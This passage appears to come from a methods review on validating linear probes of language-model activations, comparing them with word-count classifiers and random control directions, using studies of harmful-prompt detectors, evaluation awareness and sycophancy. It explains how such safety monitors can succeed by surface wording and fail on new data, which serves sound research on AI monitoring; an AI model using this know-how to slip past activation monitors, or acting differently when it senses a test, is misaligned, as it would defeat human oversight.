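Special tokens, which are not part of the user's text, include the start-of-text token and the chat template markers that show who is speaking and where each turn ends. These tokens reveal the label if the researcher formats the two classes differently, for example by putting user requests into the template and feeding in benchmark questions as raw text. Counting the markers then gives an AUROC of 1, and a probe can do equally well by detecting the template. If every prompt is a single message in the same template, the count is constant and its AUROC is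 0.5. In longer conversations, the count depends on the number of turns, which can differ between classes even when the total length doesn't. Tsatsos avoided the problem by feeding in every prompt as raw text, with no template or start token.

Special characters, such as brackets, digits, line breaks and the letters that label multiple-choice options, are part of the text. A question with options marked "(A)" to "(D)" contains eight brackets, while a user's request of the same length may contain none. The heuristic classifier, which reached only 0.598 on the evaluation-awareness prompts, works as it does for length, with the number of special characters, c, in place of T. Longer prompts tend to contain more special characters, so c partly measures length, and dividing it by the number of characters can reverse the ranking. For example, a 1,000-character prompt with 20 special characters has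 a higher count but a lower rate than a 200-character prompt with 10. A probe could pick up either the count or the rate, so both are worth computing.

Ordinary words are the richest source of cues, and sometimes one kind of word is enough to classify a text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested whether a probe could identify questions about events after a model's training data ended. The probe was 98.2% accurate, but nearly all of these questions mention a year, and classifiers that used only the text were 94.0% to 95.2% accurate. Kazei therefore treats the probe's score as a check that the questions work as intended, not as evidence about the model's internals.

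### From a single count to TF-IDF

A single count works only if the researcher guesses the right cue. A bag-of-words classifier instead counts every word in the training vocabulary and learns a weight for each. It ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same counts. Adding n-grams, which are sequences of n adjacent words, recovers some of the order. Character n-grams are sequences of adjacent characters, so "hack", "hacker" and "hacking" share features.

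Raw counts give too much influence to words that occur everywhere. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, corrects this. In the standard form that *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023) gives, the value for word v in a prompt is

x_v = tf_v · log(N/df_v),

where tf_v is the word's share of the words in the prompt, N is the number of training prompts, and df_v is the number of them that contain the word. Suppose "how" occurs in 200 of 400 prompts and "kill" in 8. In a six-word prompt that contains each once, "how" gets (1/6)·log 2 ≈ 0.12 and "kill" gets (1/6)·log 50 ≈ 0.65. A word that occurs in every prompt gets zero.

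A logistic regression then scores the prompt as Σ w_v x_v + b. This is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, with word values in place of activations. Naive Bayes, a common alternative, computes the weights directly from the word counts. If "bomb" makes up one in 500 words of the harmful training prompts and one in 50,000 of the harmless ones, each occurrence adds log 100 ≈ 4.6 to the score.

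By default, the word counters in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, discard punctuation and one-letter words. A word baseline built with these defaults misses brackets, option letters and line breaks, so it doesn't replace a count of special characters.

A text-only classifier's performance also depends on the amount of training data. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained TF-IDF classifiers to detect toxic chat messages. The AUROC was 0.668 with 25 labelled examples, 0.836 with 500, and 0.904 with the full set of about 5,082. A text-only classifier has to learn each word's relevance from the labels, whereas a probe uses a model that has already learned which words are related from vast amounts of text. With few labels, a probe can therefore outperform a text-only classifier even if it uses only information about the words.

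### A probe on the input embeddings

Training a probe on the model's input embeddings removes much of that advantage. The embedding of a token is the vector h_0 that the model looks up before any layer has run, so it is the same wherever the token occurs. Let e_v be the embedding of token v and c_v the number of times v occurs in a prompt of T tokens. The average embedding is Σ (c_v/T) e_v, and a linear probe gives it the score

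s = Σ (c_v/T)(w·e_v) + b.

A linear probe on the average of a prompt's token embeddings is a bag-of-words classifier in which token v has weight w·e_v, where w is the probe's weight vector and e_v is the token's embedding. In Llama-3.2-3B, the 3,072 numbers in w set the weights of about 128,000 tokens, so the probe doesn't learn each weight separately. Since related words tend to have similar embeddings, a weight learned from "furious" partly carries over to "enraged", even if "enraged" never occurs in the training prompts. The baseline also assigns weights to punctuation, line breaks and any special tokens that the average includes.

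The derivation assumes that the model adds no position information to its embeddings, which holds for the Llama and Qwen models. It also assumes that the embeddings are averaged over the prompt. If every prompt ends with the same template marker, the last token's embedding is identical for all of them, so a classifier that uses only that embedding has an AUROC of 0.5. The embedding baseline should therefore average over the prompt even when the probe being tested reads only the last token.

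Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) ran this baseline alongside TF-IDF in *From Encoding to Generation*. They trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to identify which of ten emotions a short description of a situation expresses, and tested them on 800 descriptions. Guessing gives 10%. The embedding probe reached 54.5%, TF-IDF 54.6%, and the best probe, at layer 11, 63.6%. The nine-point gain is more than three standard errors, so the layers between the embedding and layer 11 probably add information that word counts don't capture, although the words alone account for most of the accuracy.

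The probe's gain over TF-IDF also depends on which emotions are compared. In separate pairwise tests, the layer-11 probe distinguished "furious" from "grateful" with 98.0% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for TF-IDF. On "afraid" and "terrified" it reached 60.3%, slightly below TF-IDF's 61.4%. People may use those two labels almost interchangeably, in which case no classifier could do much better.

### Tsatsos's comparison on two test sets

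Tsatsos chose prompts designed so that their vocabulary would not reveal the label. XSTest contains 250 safe requests that sound alarming and 200 unsafe ones with the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" He divided the prompts into eight groups, each pairing a type of safe request with its unsafe counterpart, and always tested on a group he had left out of training. The probes were logistic regressions on activations averaged over the last eight tokens.

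He then trained probes and text-only classifiers on all of XSTest and applied them to OR-Bench, a separate benchmark. It has 1,319 harmless prompts that also sound harmful and 655 prompts that are toxic according to the benchmark's own moderation. The table gives AUROCs.

| Predictor | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | 0.508 | – |
| Single words (TF-IDF) | 0.679 | – |
| Words and word pairs (TF-IDF) | 0.680 | – |
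| Sequences of 3 to 5 characters (TF-IDF) | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |

On XSTest the probes score 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier, and they score higher in all eight groups for all four models. The length result averages 0.508, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the result ranged from 0.21 to 0.83 across the eight groups. Unsafe prompts were much longer than safe ones in some groups and much shorter in others.

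The probes' lead on XSTest may overstate how much they use meaning in context. The text-only classifiers had at most 450 training prompts, and in Lee and Kondor's experiment TF-IDF was still improving well beyond that. Also, because whole groups were left out of training, many words in the test prompts never occur in the training prompts. A probe can still use these words if their activations resemble the activations of words it was trained on. A probe on the embeddings would show how much of the lead comes from this, but Tsatsos discarded the embedding output when he extracted the activations.

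On OR-Bench, the probes' lead over the text-only classifier shrinks to between 0.03 and 0.20. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% intervals of the two overlap. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. They flagged at most 3% of 500 ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to whether a prompt sounds harmful.

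The choice of harmless prompts strongly affects the score. When Tsatsos compared the toxic prompts with the ordinary instructions, every probe reached an AUROC between 0.944 and 0.998. A study that used only ordinary instructions as its harmless class would have reported near-perfect detectors.

He mainly asked whether a probe trained on a base model still works on models that developers later derive from it, and he found that it does. When he applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each base model, the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. But a probe that responds to alarming wording can keep its AUROC for that reason alone, so successful transfer doesn't show what the probe detects.

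### Word counts that match probes for malicious requests

Researchers trained many earlier probes for malicious requests on one dataset of harmful prompts and another of ordinary ones, without trying to match their wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) rebuilt such probes for models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using the last token's activations at the last layer. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier using single words and short word sequences was between 84% and 100% accurate, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets.

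The probes did much worse on new datasets. For example, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B, trained to separate the harmful ForbiddenQuestions from the ordinary instructions in Alpaca, flagged only 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. A poorly placed threshold can cause part of this drop. When Tsatsos set his thresholds to flag 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes flagged only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, although they still ranked those prompts better than chance. But at the same threshold, the Llama-3.1-70B probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts in the Dolly dataset, a higher rate than for the harmful requests in AdvBench.

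To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in each prompt while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The new prompts were harmless, yet the probes classed 63% to 92% of them as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless prompts from two of the datasets, the probes classed 83% to 100% of them correctly, so they had evidently relied heavily on phrasing.

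Individual words also mattered, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest as harmful. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. The models could tell harmful from harmless requests, but the training data had let the probes succeed without using that ability.

### Probes that outperformed word counts on new data

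On six outside datasets, by contrast, McKenzie and colleagues' best probes for high-stakes conversations did far better than the best word-based classifier, which used TF-IDF. The probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.91. Words predicted the label well in their training data too, where a bag-of-words classifier reached 88.9% accuracy. Among its strongest signs were "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "whiskers" for low stakes.

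Several differences between the two studies could explain this. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write their training prompts in pairs, one from each class, and instructed it to make the two as similar as possible. Wang and colleagues took the two classes from different collections, so anything typical of one collection predicted the label. McKenzie and colleagues also used activations from every token at a middle layer, and they report AUROC, which does not require a threshold.

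Lee and Kondor looked more closely at how much the words contribute. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and converted them for use on other models using unlabelled text. They trained TF-IDF classifiers on all the labelled training texts for each task. They used the standard test sets, a test set that excluded prompts containing any of the 50 most predictive words, and another in which both classes had similar vocabulary. The table gives AUROCs, with the probes converted for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

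| Task | Standard: TF-IDF / probe | Keywords removed: TF-IDF / probe | Vocabulary matched: TF-IDF / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.845 / 0.966 | 0.702 / 0.944 | 0.831 / 0.969 |
| Toxicity | 0.904 / 0.951 | 0.751 / 0.969 | 0.706 / 0.852 |
| Content moderation | 0.867 / 0.836 | 0.784 / 0.907 | 0.725 / 0.767 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.982 / 0.934 | – | 0.828 / 0.778 |

The probe's advantage is clearest on sentiment, which Lee and Kondor attribute to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine. On toxicity, the probe leads by less than 0.05 in standard testing and by 0.15 to 0.22 on the harder tests. In the jailbreaking data, which contain attempts to get around a model's safety training, every positive test prompt included at least one of the 50 words, so removing prompts with those words left no positive examples.

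The keyword test is biased against TF-IDF because it removes exactly the prompts that this classifier handles best, so the drop in TF-IDF's performance is unsurprising. The probes lost little or nothing on the same prompts, which is more informative.

### What a tie with a text-only classifier implies

Wang and colleagues take the similar scores of Naive Bayes and their probes as a sign that both rely on surface patterns. Similar scores can't establish that by themselves. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of prompts may make the same errors, or they may agree on as few as 90% of prompts. Even complete agreement wouldn't show whether the probes detect the words or the concept if the two always occur together in the data. The edited prompts in their study provide much better evidence, because phrasing and harm no longer coincide in them.

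The gap between a probe and a text baseline may also be small because the baseline is already close to the maximum score. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with TF-IDF on the models' responses. For Gemma-3-12B, the probes led by only 0.01 to 0.03, but TF-IDF scored 0.97 on the factual questions, so no probe could have led by more than 0.03 there. For Llama-3.1-8B, TF-IDF scored 0.84 and 0.88, and the probes led by 0.03 to 0.08.

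In Lee and Kondor's content moderation results, TF-IDF beats the probe in the standard comparison. Without the keywords, the probe leads by 0.12, although its 95% interval is wide, from 0.72 to 1.0. The standard comparison can therefore mislead, since on its own it could suggest that the probe is a poor keyword detector.

A probe that clearly outperforms a word-based baseline may still rely on particular words. McKenzie and colleagues' probe far outperformed TF-IDF, but it classified a harmless question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes. When they deleted the word "emergency", the classification changed. Deleting a word tests its influence directly, which comparing overall scores cannot do.

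### When beating the words is not a fair demand

A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain information about the label that the text lacks. A powerful enough text-only classifier, such as a copy of the model with the probe attached, would match any probe exactly. When a probe beats a TF-IDF classifier, it has therefore used information that word counts miss and that is easy to read from the activations.

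For some concepts, the words are legitimate evidence. Slurs are part of what makes a message toxic, so a classifier that counts them is tracking toxicity, if crudely. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) describes a similar case with probes that identify the operations in a model's written reasoning. The probes beat the best text-only classifier overall in all three models, but not on decomposition, which is easy to identify from stock phrases. Even if a model represented that step well, its probe would have little room to improve on the text-only classifier.

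Classifiers that use a whole language model can also beat word counts by only a narrow margin. *Baszta* (2026) reports a Polish safety classifier, built by fine-tuning a transformer, that averaged 0.911 across categories on data like its training set. TF-IDF with logistic regression reached 0.868. On a new dataset, the scores fell to 0.496 and 0.462. A narrow margin over word counts can therefore result from the task and its data rather than a weakness specific to probes.

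To support the claim that a model represents harm as distinct from alarming vocabulary, a probe needs to outperform a text-only classifier, preferably on prompts like those in XSTest. This isn't necessary if the claim is only that a property can be decoded from the activations. For monitoring, if a text-only classifier does as well as the probe on the prompts that the monitor will meet in use, it is the simpler choice because it doesn't need access to activations.

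A fair baseline must also use the same text the model had. *Why2Speak* (2026) finds that probes for a model's decision to intervene beat TF-IDF only modestly before the model reasons but substantially afterwards. However, the TF-IDF classifier used only the prompt, while the later activations also reflect the written reasoning. The larger gap shows that reasoning adds information about the decision. The baseline would have to include the reasoning too to test whether word counts would miss that information.

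Some baselines include more than surface properties. Kazei compared each probe with the strongest of four baselines, one of which included a human annotator's judgement of how hard the questions were. A probe that predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly beat the strongest baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. But the model's accuracy ranged from 62.2% on well-known facts to 19.5% on events after its training data ended, so the annotator's categories already predicted correctness well. Even if the model accurately represented a question's difficulty, that would not count in its favour in this comparison. A probe that predicted whether a model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly beat the strongest baseline by 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B.

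## Random Gaussian control directions

A random control direction is applied to the same activations as the trained probe, but it is drawn at random to test whether almost any direction would do as well as the trained one. Text-only classifiers are a different baseline, trained on the same labels without the activations.

### Drawing and scoring a control direction

Nguyen and colleagues drew their controls from a Gaussian distribution "matching the trained probe's statistics" and applied them at the probe's layer. The natural reading of "statistics" is the mean and standard deviation of the probe's coordinates. For a trained direction w with d coordinates, the procedure is then:

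1. Compute the mean m and the standard deviation s of the d numbers in w.
2. Draw d independent values from a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation. Together they form the control direction v.
3. Score every test prompt with v·x at the same layer, on the same tokens and with the same pooling rule.
4. Compute the AUROC, then repeat with new draws.

If w has length 1, its squared coordinates add up to 1, so m² + s² = 1/d. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 coordinates, so s is about 1/√8,192, or 0.011, if m is close to zero. Scaling a vector of standard Gaussian values to length 1 gives the same figure, because its coordinates then have a variance of about 1/d, as *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) notes. Vectors drawn this way are called isotropic because every direction is equally likely.

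Scaling v to match the size of w does not change the AUROC, because multiplying v by a positive number leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Drawing v from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 therefore gives the same AUROC as using 0.011. Size matters only in other tests, such as applying the probe's own threshold to the control, or adding the vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour.

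Matching the mean has an effect, though usually a small one. If the mean m isn't zero, every random draw v shares the constant component (m, m, …, m) with w, so their expected dot product is dm². For m = 0.001 and d = 8,192 this is 0.008, less than the overlap two unrelated directions typically have by chance. Setting m to zero when drawing v removes this expected overlap.

### Why the average is 0.5 on any dataset

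When the Gaussian has mean m = 0, the directions v and −v are equally likely. Their AUROCs always average 0.5; if v has an AUROC of 0.7, for example, −v has an AUROC of 0.3. The expected AUROC of a random direction is therefore 0.5, however far apart the two classes are.

This makes the usual way of reporting the control uninformative, because the average over many draws will be near 0.5 by construction, regardless of the activations or the probe. The spread is useful because it shows how often a random direction scores as far from 0.5 as the trained probe does. It can't be recovered from a single figure, such as the 0.517 from the evaluation-awareness study.

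The symmetry argument works only if reversing the direction reverses the sign of the pooled score. This is true of mean and last-token pooling, but not of maximum pooling. With maximum pooling, −v selects the token that scored lowest under v, which is usually a different token, and longer prompts tend to have higher maxima under both directions. Suppose positive prompts have 100 tokens, negative prompts have 10, and all token scores are independent draws from the same distribution. In a pair of one positive and one negative prompt, the highest of the 110 scores comes from the longer prompt with probability 100/110, so random directions would average an AUROC of 0.91. The control's average is informative with maximum pooling because it includes the advantage that longer prompts get from the pooling rule.

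### How far random directions stray from chance

For mean or last-token pooling, the size of the spread follows from two properties of the pooled activations. Let δ be the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, and Σ the covariance matrix within each class. Along a random direction v, the gap between the classes' mean scores is v·δ. This has a standard deviation of s|δ| across draws. The variance of the scores within a class is vᵀΣv, which averages s² tr Σ, where the trace tr Σ is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. Dividing the typical gap by the typical standard deviation gives

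typical d′ of a random direction ≈ |δ| / √(tr Σ).

The factor s cancels, so the size of the vector is irrelevant. When d′ is small, the AUROC differs from 0.5 by about 0.28 times d′.

Suppose each of 8,192 coordinates has a variance of 1 and the class means are 3 apart. Along δ, d′ is 3 and the AUROC is 0.983. Along a random direction, d′ is typically 3/√8,192, or 0.033, so the AUROC is about 0.5 ± 0.01. The AUROC is this low because a random direction is almost perpendicular to δ. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) points out that a random direction's squared overlap with any fixed direction averages 1/d, which is 1/8,192 here. The angle between a random direction and δ is therefore typically more than 89 degrees.

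The figure of 0.01 assumes an unlimited supply of test prompts. In a finite test set, the class means contain sampling error, which adds up over thousands of coordinates. With 200 prompts in each class, it adds about 8,192 × (1/200 + 1/200), or 82, to a true |δ|² of 9. The spread of the AUROC rises to about 0.03, nearly all of it from sampling error. A spread no wider than this is therefore not evidence that random directions separate the classes.

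Real activations can behave quite differently from this example. Noël derived the same formula to explain why arbitrary directions do fairly well on the evaluation-awareness prompts. In his models, |δ|²/tr Σ was two to three orders of magnitude larger than 1/d, the value he would expect if the separation lay in a single direction. For arbitrary directions, the formula gave an average AUROC of 0.570, and he observed 0.599. These averages can exceed 0.5 because his measure counts distance from 0.5 whether the AUROC is above or below it. A study that uses this measure should therefore compare its probe with a value near 0.6 on these prompts, and with a higher value if it also picks the best layer.

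Noël presents the formula as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The ratio |δ|²/tr Σ differed by a factor of 8.2 between models, while the observed AUROC stayed between 0.593 and 0.605. One possible reason is that the conversion from d′ to AUROC assumes both classes have the same covariance, which is probably not true of multiple-choice questions and free-form requests.

Random directions can also separate real data outside language models. *Benchmarks for Image Classification and Other High-dimensional Pattern Recognition Problems* (2018) builds a simple classifier by projecting the data onto a random direction and choosing the best threshold. Its premise is that images and other high-dimensional data have so much structure that a single random dimension will probably reveal some of it.

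### When one coordinate dominates

The AUROCs of random directions spread very widely if a single coordinate has most of the variance and most of the class difference. Suppose the classes differ by a d′ of 1.5 on that coordinate, and the other coordinates barely affect the scores. A random direction then ranks the prompts by that coordinate, in reverse order if its weight there is negative. Except for the few directions whose weight there is close to zero, every random direction has an AUROC of about 0.86 or 0.14.

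The average is still 0.5. A researcher who trained a probe on these activations, obtained 0.86 and reported that random directions averaged 0.50 would appear to have found a highly specific direction, although half of all random directions do equally well. This invalidates only the claim that training had to find a special direction. The probe would still classify prompts correctly, and the coordinate might represent exactly the intended property.

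Whether this can happen depends on how evenly the variance is distributed. A common measure is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²,

where the λ_i are the variances along the principal axes of the activations. It equals d if all axes have the same variance and 1 if a single axis has all of it. It also determines how reliable the spread formula is, because the variance of a random direction's scores differs from its average by a relative amount of about √(2/PR). That is 1.6% for a PR of 8,192, 22% for a PR of 43, and 141% for a PR of 1.

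*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures these quantities in three commonly probed models. The last column gives the participation ratio after each coordinate is divided by its standard deviation.

| Model | Variance in the largest coordinate | PR, raw | PR, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 43 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 89 |
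| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 39 |

Coordinates that rise and fall together count as one axis, so Qwen's ratio can be 1.0 even though its largest coordinate accounts for only 59% of the variance. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the low values to the massive activations described earlier.

Token position also matters. For Llama, the outlier affects the tokens of the request. At the template token just before the model's reply, the raw participation ratio is about 10, and no single coordinate dominates. A control drawn and scored at one position therefore can't replace a control at another.

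A dominant coordinate harms the control only if it also separates the classes. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, found such coordinates in some fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned eight small models on five classification tasks, then tried to solve each task with a threshold on the coordinate that had the highest variance. This scored 79.7% on average in GPT-2, compared with 81.9% for the whole model, and 69.4% in BERT, compared with 83.6%. Fine-tuning may have moved the label into that coordinate, so these results may not hold for a model that was not trained for the task.

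Prompt length can produce the same situation without any fine-tuning. In the earlier calculation for LLaMA2-13B, the first token's largest coordinate, averaged over the prompt, differed by about 19.2 between 50-token and 200-token prompts. If the positive prompts are the short ones and each of the other 5,119 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class, the typical d′ of a random direction is 19.2/(0.1 × √5,119), or about 2.7. Half of all random directions would then score above 0.90 or below 0.10, only because they order the prompts by length. A wide spread is therefore a reason to check the pooling rule and the largest coordinates before interpreting the probe.

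### Random directions in studies of evaluation awareness

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report the most extensive published control of this kind for evaluation awareness. They studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters from the Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Nemotron families. Their probe is a difference-of-means direction computed from 16 pairs of short prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one presents it as coming from a real user and the other as part of an evaluation. They read activations at the last token and tested the probe on 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 100 user requests from WildChat. At its best layer, the probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.7 in every model.

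As a control, Heidari and colleagues drew a standard Gaussian vector at each layer, scaled it to length 1, and scored it on the same kind of test set. They repeated this with ten seeds. The average score stayed near 0.5 at every layer of all six models, with narrow one-standard-deviation bands. They conclude that the separation comes from the probe's direction and isn't a generic property of the activations.

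The narrow bands support that conclusion, but the averages would have been near 0.5 regardless. With 100 prompts per class, sampling error alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.04. Bands about that wide mean that no dominant coordinate separates MASK from WildChat at the last token. The paper is inconsistent about whether the test prompts stayed fixed or changed with each seed, but the expected width is about the same either way, because the sampling error in a single fixed test set affects each random direction differently.

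The probe's headline score also comes from its best layer, and the bands don't account for that selection. In a model with 64 layers, the best of 64 independent random directions would average about 0.60 on a test of this size. A probe at 0.7 still exceeds that, but by 0.1 rather than 0.2.

One result lacks a matching control. In Nemotron3-49B, the last-token probe works only in the earliest layers, so the researchers also averaged its score over all tokens. From the middle layers onward, this gave an AUROC of about 0.3, a separation in the wrong direction. The researchers tested the random directions on the last token in all six models, so the spread of their AUROCs under averaging is unknown. A first token with massive activations could widen that spread considerably.

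Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found a much wider spread among random directions in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They built a probe for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and tested it on 120 held-out prompts from the collection that Nguyen and colleagues used. The probe reached 0.814 at its best layer. Ten random directions at that layer averaged 0.476, with a standard deviation of 0.102.

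Sampling error on 120 prompts produces a standard deviation of only about 0.053, so random directions at this layer seem to separate the two groups somewhat. Their typical d′ is about 0.3, although ten draws give only a rough estimate. The probe scores about three standard deviations above 0.5, which is good evidence that its direction is better than a typical random one. But Feng and colleagues chose the layer by its score on the same 120 prompts. If the spread were equally wide at all 63 layers they compared, and the layers were independent, the best random direction would score about 0.74 on average. Much of the 0.34 gap between the probe and the control would then disappear.

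Heidari and colleagues also compared probes with random directions in a test where the comparison changed the interpretation of the result. They correlated the probe's score for each prompt with a rating of how clearly the model's output showed awareness of being tested. Their baseline was the highest correlation that random directions reached over ten seeds, instead of the average. In four of the six models, the probe's best correlation was below this baseline. In the other two, it was slightly above, at 0.188 against 0.134 for Qwen3-32B and 0.159 against 0.124 for Olmo3-7B. Averaging the random directions' positive and negative correlations would have given a baseline close to zero and made all six probes look informative.

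### How many directions to draw

The comparison with random directions can be expressed as a p-value. If k of B random directions score at least as high as the probe,

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

With ten random directions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the probe beats them all. *Geometric Evolution Maps* states this limit for its own ten random directions. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 directions, and one below 0.01 requires at least 100. If the researcher chose the probe's sign after seeing the test scores, k should include every random direction that scores at least as far from 0.5 as the probe, whether above or below.

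Testing a thousand random directions takes very little compute, because the model has to process the prompts only once and, with mean or last-token pooling, a single matrix multiplication scores all the directions. Reporting the 95th and 99th percentiles of a thousand draws, together with the probe's rank among them, would therefore be far more informative than reporting the mean of ten.

The random directions also need the same number of attempts as the probe. If the researcher picked the best of 80 layers, each random trial should consist of 80 directions, one per layer, of which only the best counts. Independent draws at each layer make this comparison too strict, because trained directions at neighbouring layers resemble each other and so provide fewer separate chances of a high score. Noël addressed this by making the random directions change gradually from layer to layer:

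v_ℓ = ρ v_{ℓ−1} + √(1 − ρ²) z_ℓ,

where z_ℓ is a fresh Gaussian vector and ρ = 0.89 is the correlation he measured between trained directions at adjacent layers. In six of seven models, the directions he had built from evaluation prompts scored below this control. He gives that result limited weight, because his random directions still lose their similarity faster over several layers than the trained ones do. They therefore get more effective attempts, which raises the score to beat.

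### Directions that follow the activations' covariance

Isotropic directions are easy to beat if the activations vary mainly along a few axes. Most isotropic directions then lie largely in parts of the space where the activations vary little, while a difference of means tends to lie where they vary more, because it is computed from them. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) makes a similar point about artificial data, arguing that exceeding an isotropic baseline is weak evidence because any structure is enough to exceed it.

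The alternative is to draw v from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, so that v tends to point along the directions in which the activations vary most. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) estimates the mean and covariance from 32,000 activations. To sample v without building the covariance matrix, a researcher can subtract the mean from each of n activations, multiply each difference by an independent standard Gaussian number, add up the products and divide by √n. The resulting vector has the same covariance as the activations.

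*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) shows how much the choice of random baseline can matter, though it tests perturbations rather than classifiers. Lee and Heimersheim pushed the activations of GPT-2 small along different directions and measured how much its next-token predictions changed, over about two million tokens. Their improved baseline was the difference between two random vectors drawn with the mean and covariance of real activations, so the means cancel.

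Pushing along covariance-matched directions changed the predictions more than pushing along isotropic ones. Differences between two real activations had nearly the same effect as the covariance-matched directions, so in this test the covariance captured most of what distinguishes real activations from isotropic noise. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder had earlier seemed to disrupt the model far more than a random change of the same size. But at the layer where Lee and Heimersheim did most of their tests, it disrupted the model about as much as a change along covariance-matched directions.

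For a classification test, the typical d′ of a covariance-matched direction is

√(δᵀΣδ / tr Σ²).

Suppose 10 of 8,192 coordinates have a standard deviation of 10 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. The class means differ by 15 on one of the ten large coordinates, so a probe that reads this coordinate has a d′ of 1.5 and an AUROC of 0.86. Isotropic directions average an AUROC of about 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the probe is eight standard deviations above their mean. Covariance-matched directions also average about 0.5, but their standard deviation is about 0.13, so the probe is fewer than three standard deviations above their mean. Only the covariance-matched comparison shows that the probe's advantage over other high-variance directions is moderate.

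The covariance should be estimated within each class or from unrelated text. If the researcher computes it from the combined test set, it includes the difference between the classes, and the random directions will tend to align with the direction they are meant to be compared with.

Two simpler methods also restrict the draws. *SteerCheck* (2026) includes a control that combines the eight main principal axes of the activations with random weights. Its average squared overlap with any fixed direction in the same eight-dimensional subspace is 1/8, compared with 1/8,192 in the full space, so it is much harder to beat. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses differences between randomly chosen activations, which automatically have the activations' covariance structure, and calls them its "most stringent non-feature baseline". In a classification test, both activations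 should come from the same class, because the difference between activations from a positive and a negative prompt would contain some of δ.

Covariance matching fails when one axis dominates the variance, because almost every draw then points along that axis, in one direction or the other. For the three models in the table above, Reblitz-Richardson reports that the 95th percentile of the cosine between covariance-matched directions was 0.26 for OLMo-3, 0.90 for Llama and 0.995 for Qwen. A thousand draws for Qwen would amount to little more than one direction and its reverse. He found the problem in a test of how much of a direction lies within a given subspace, but a ranking test would have the same problem.

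His remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, measured on activations from the same token position, excluding tokens with massive activations. The researcher then recomputes both the trained direction and the random ones in the rescaled space. This doesn't always establish whether the trained direction beats the controls. In one of his comparisons, standardising the coordinates put the direction for refusing requests above the controls, at 0.20 against 0.10, but removing the largest coordinates instead put it below them, at 0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55. He concludes that when the two corrections disagree like this, the researcher needs a different prompt format or token position, because no correction to the control will help.

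### A length detector also passes

The formulas for the spread depend only on the size and orientation of the class difference and on the covariance, not on what the difference means. In the earlier dataset, prompt length separates harmful prompts from harmless ones with a d′ of 1.5. If one direction in the activations tracks length exactly, a probe trained to detect length finds that direction and reaches the same d′.

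If there are 8,192 coordinates of equal variance and the classes differ only along the length direction, random directions have a typical d′ of 1.5/√8,192, or 0.017. With enough test prompts, they score 0.5 ± 0.005. The length detector scores about 70 standard deviations higher. A probe that detected harm with the same d′ would have the same margin, so this control can't show whether a probe detects harm or length. Drawing more random directions would only make the length detector's result more significant.

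Covariance-matched directions are no better at distinguishing a length probe from a harm probe. They would reduce a length probe's margin if length were one of the main ways the activations vary, but they would reduce a harm probe's margin just as much if harm were. In the public health chats where Pradhan and Goley found that length alone scored 0.939, a direction that tracked length would probably pass either version of the control.

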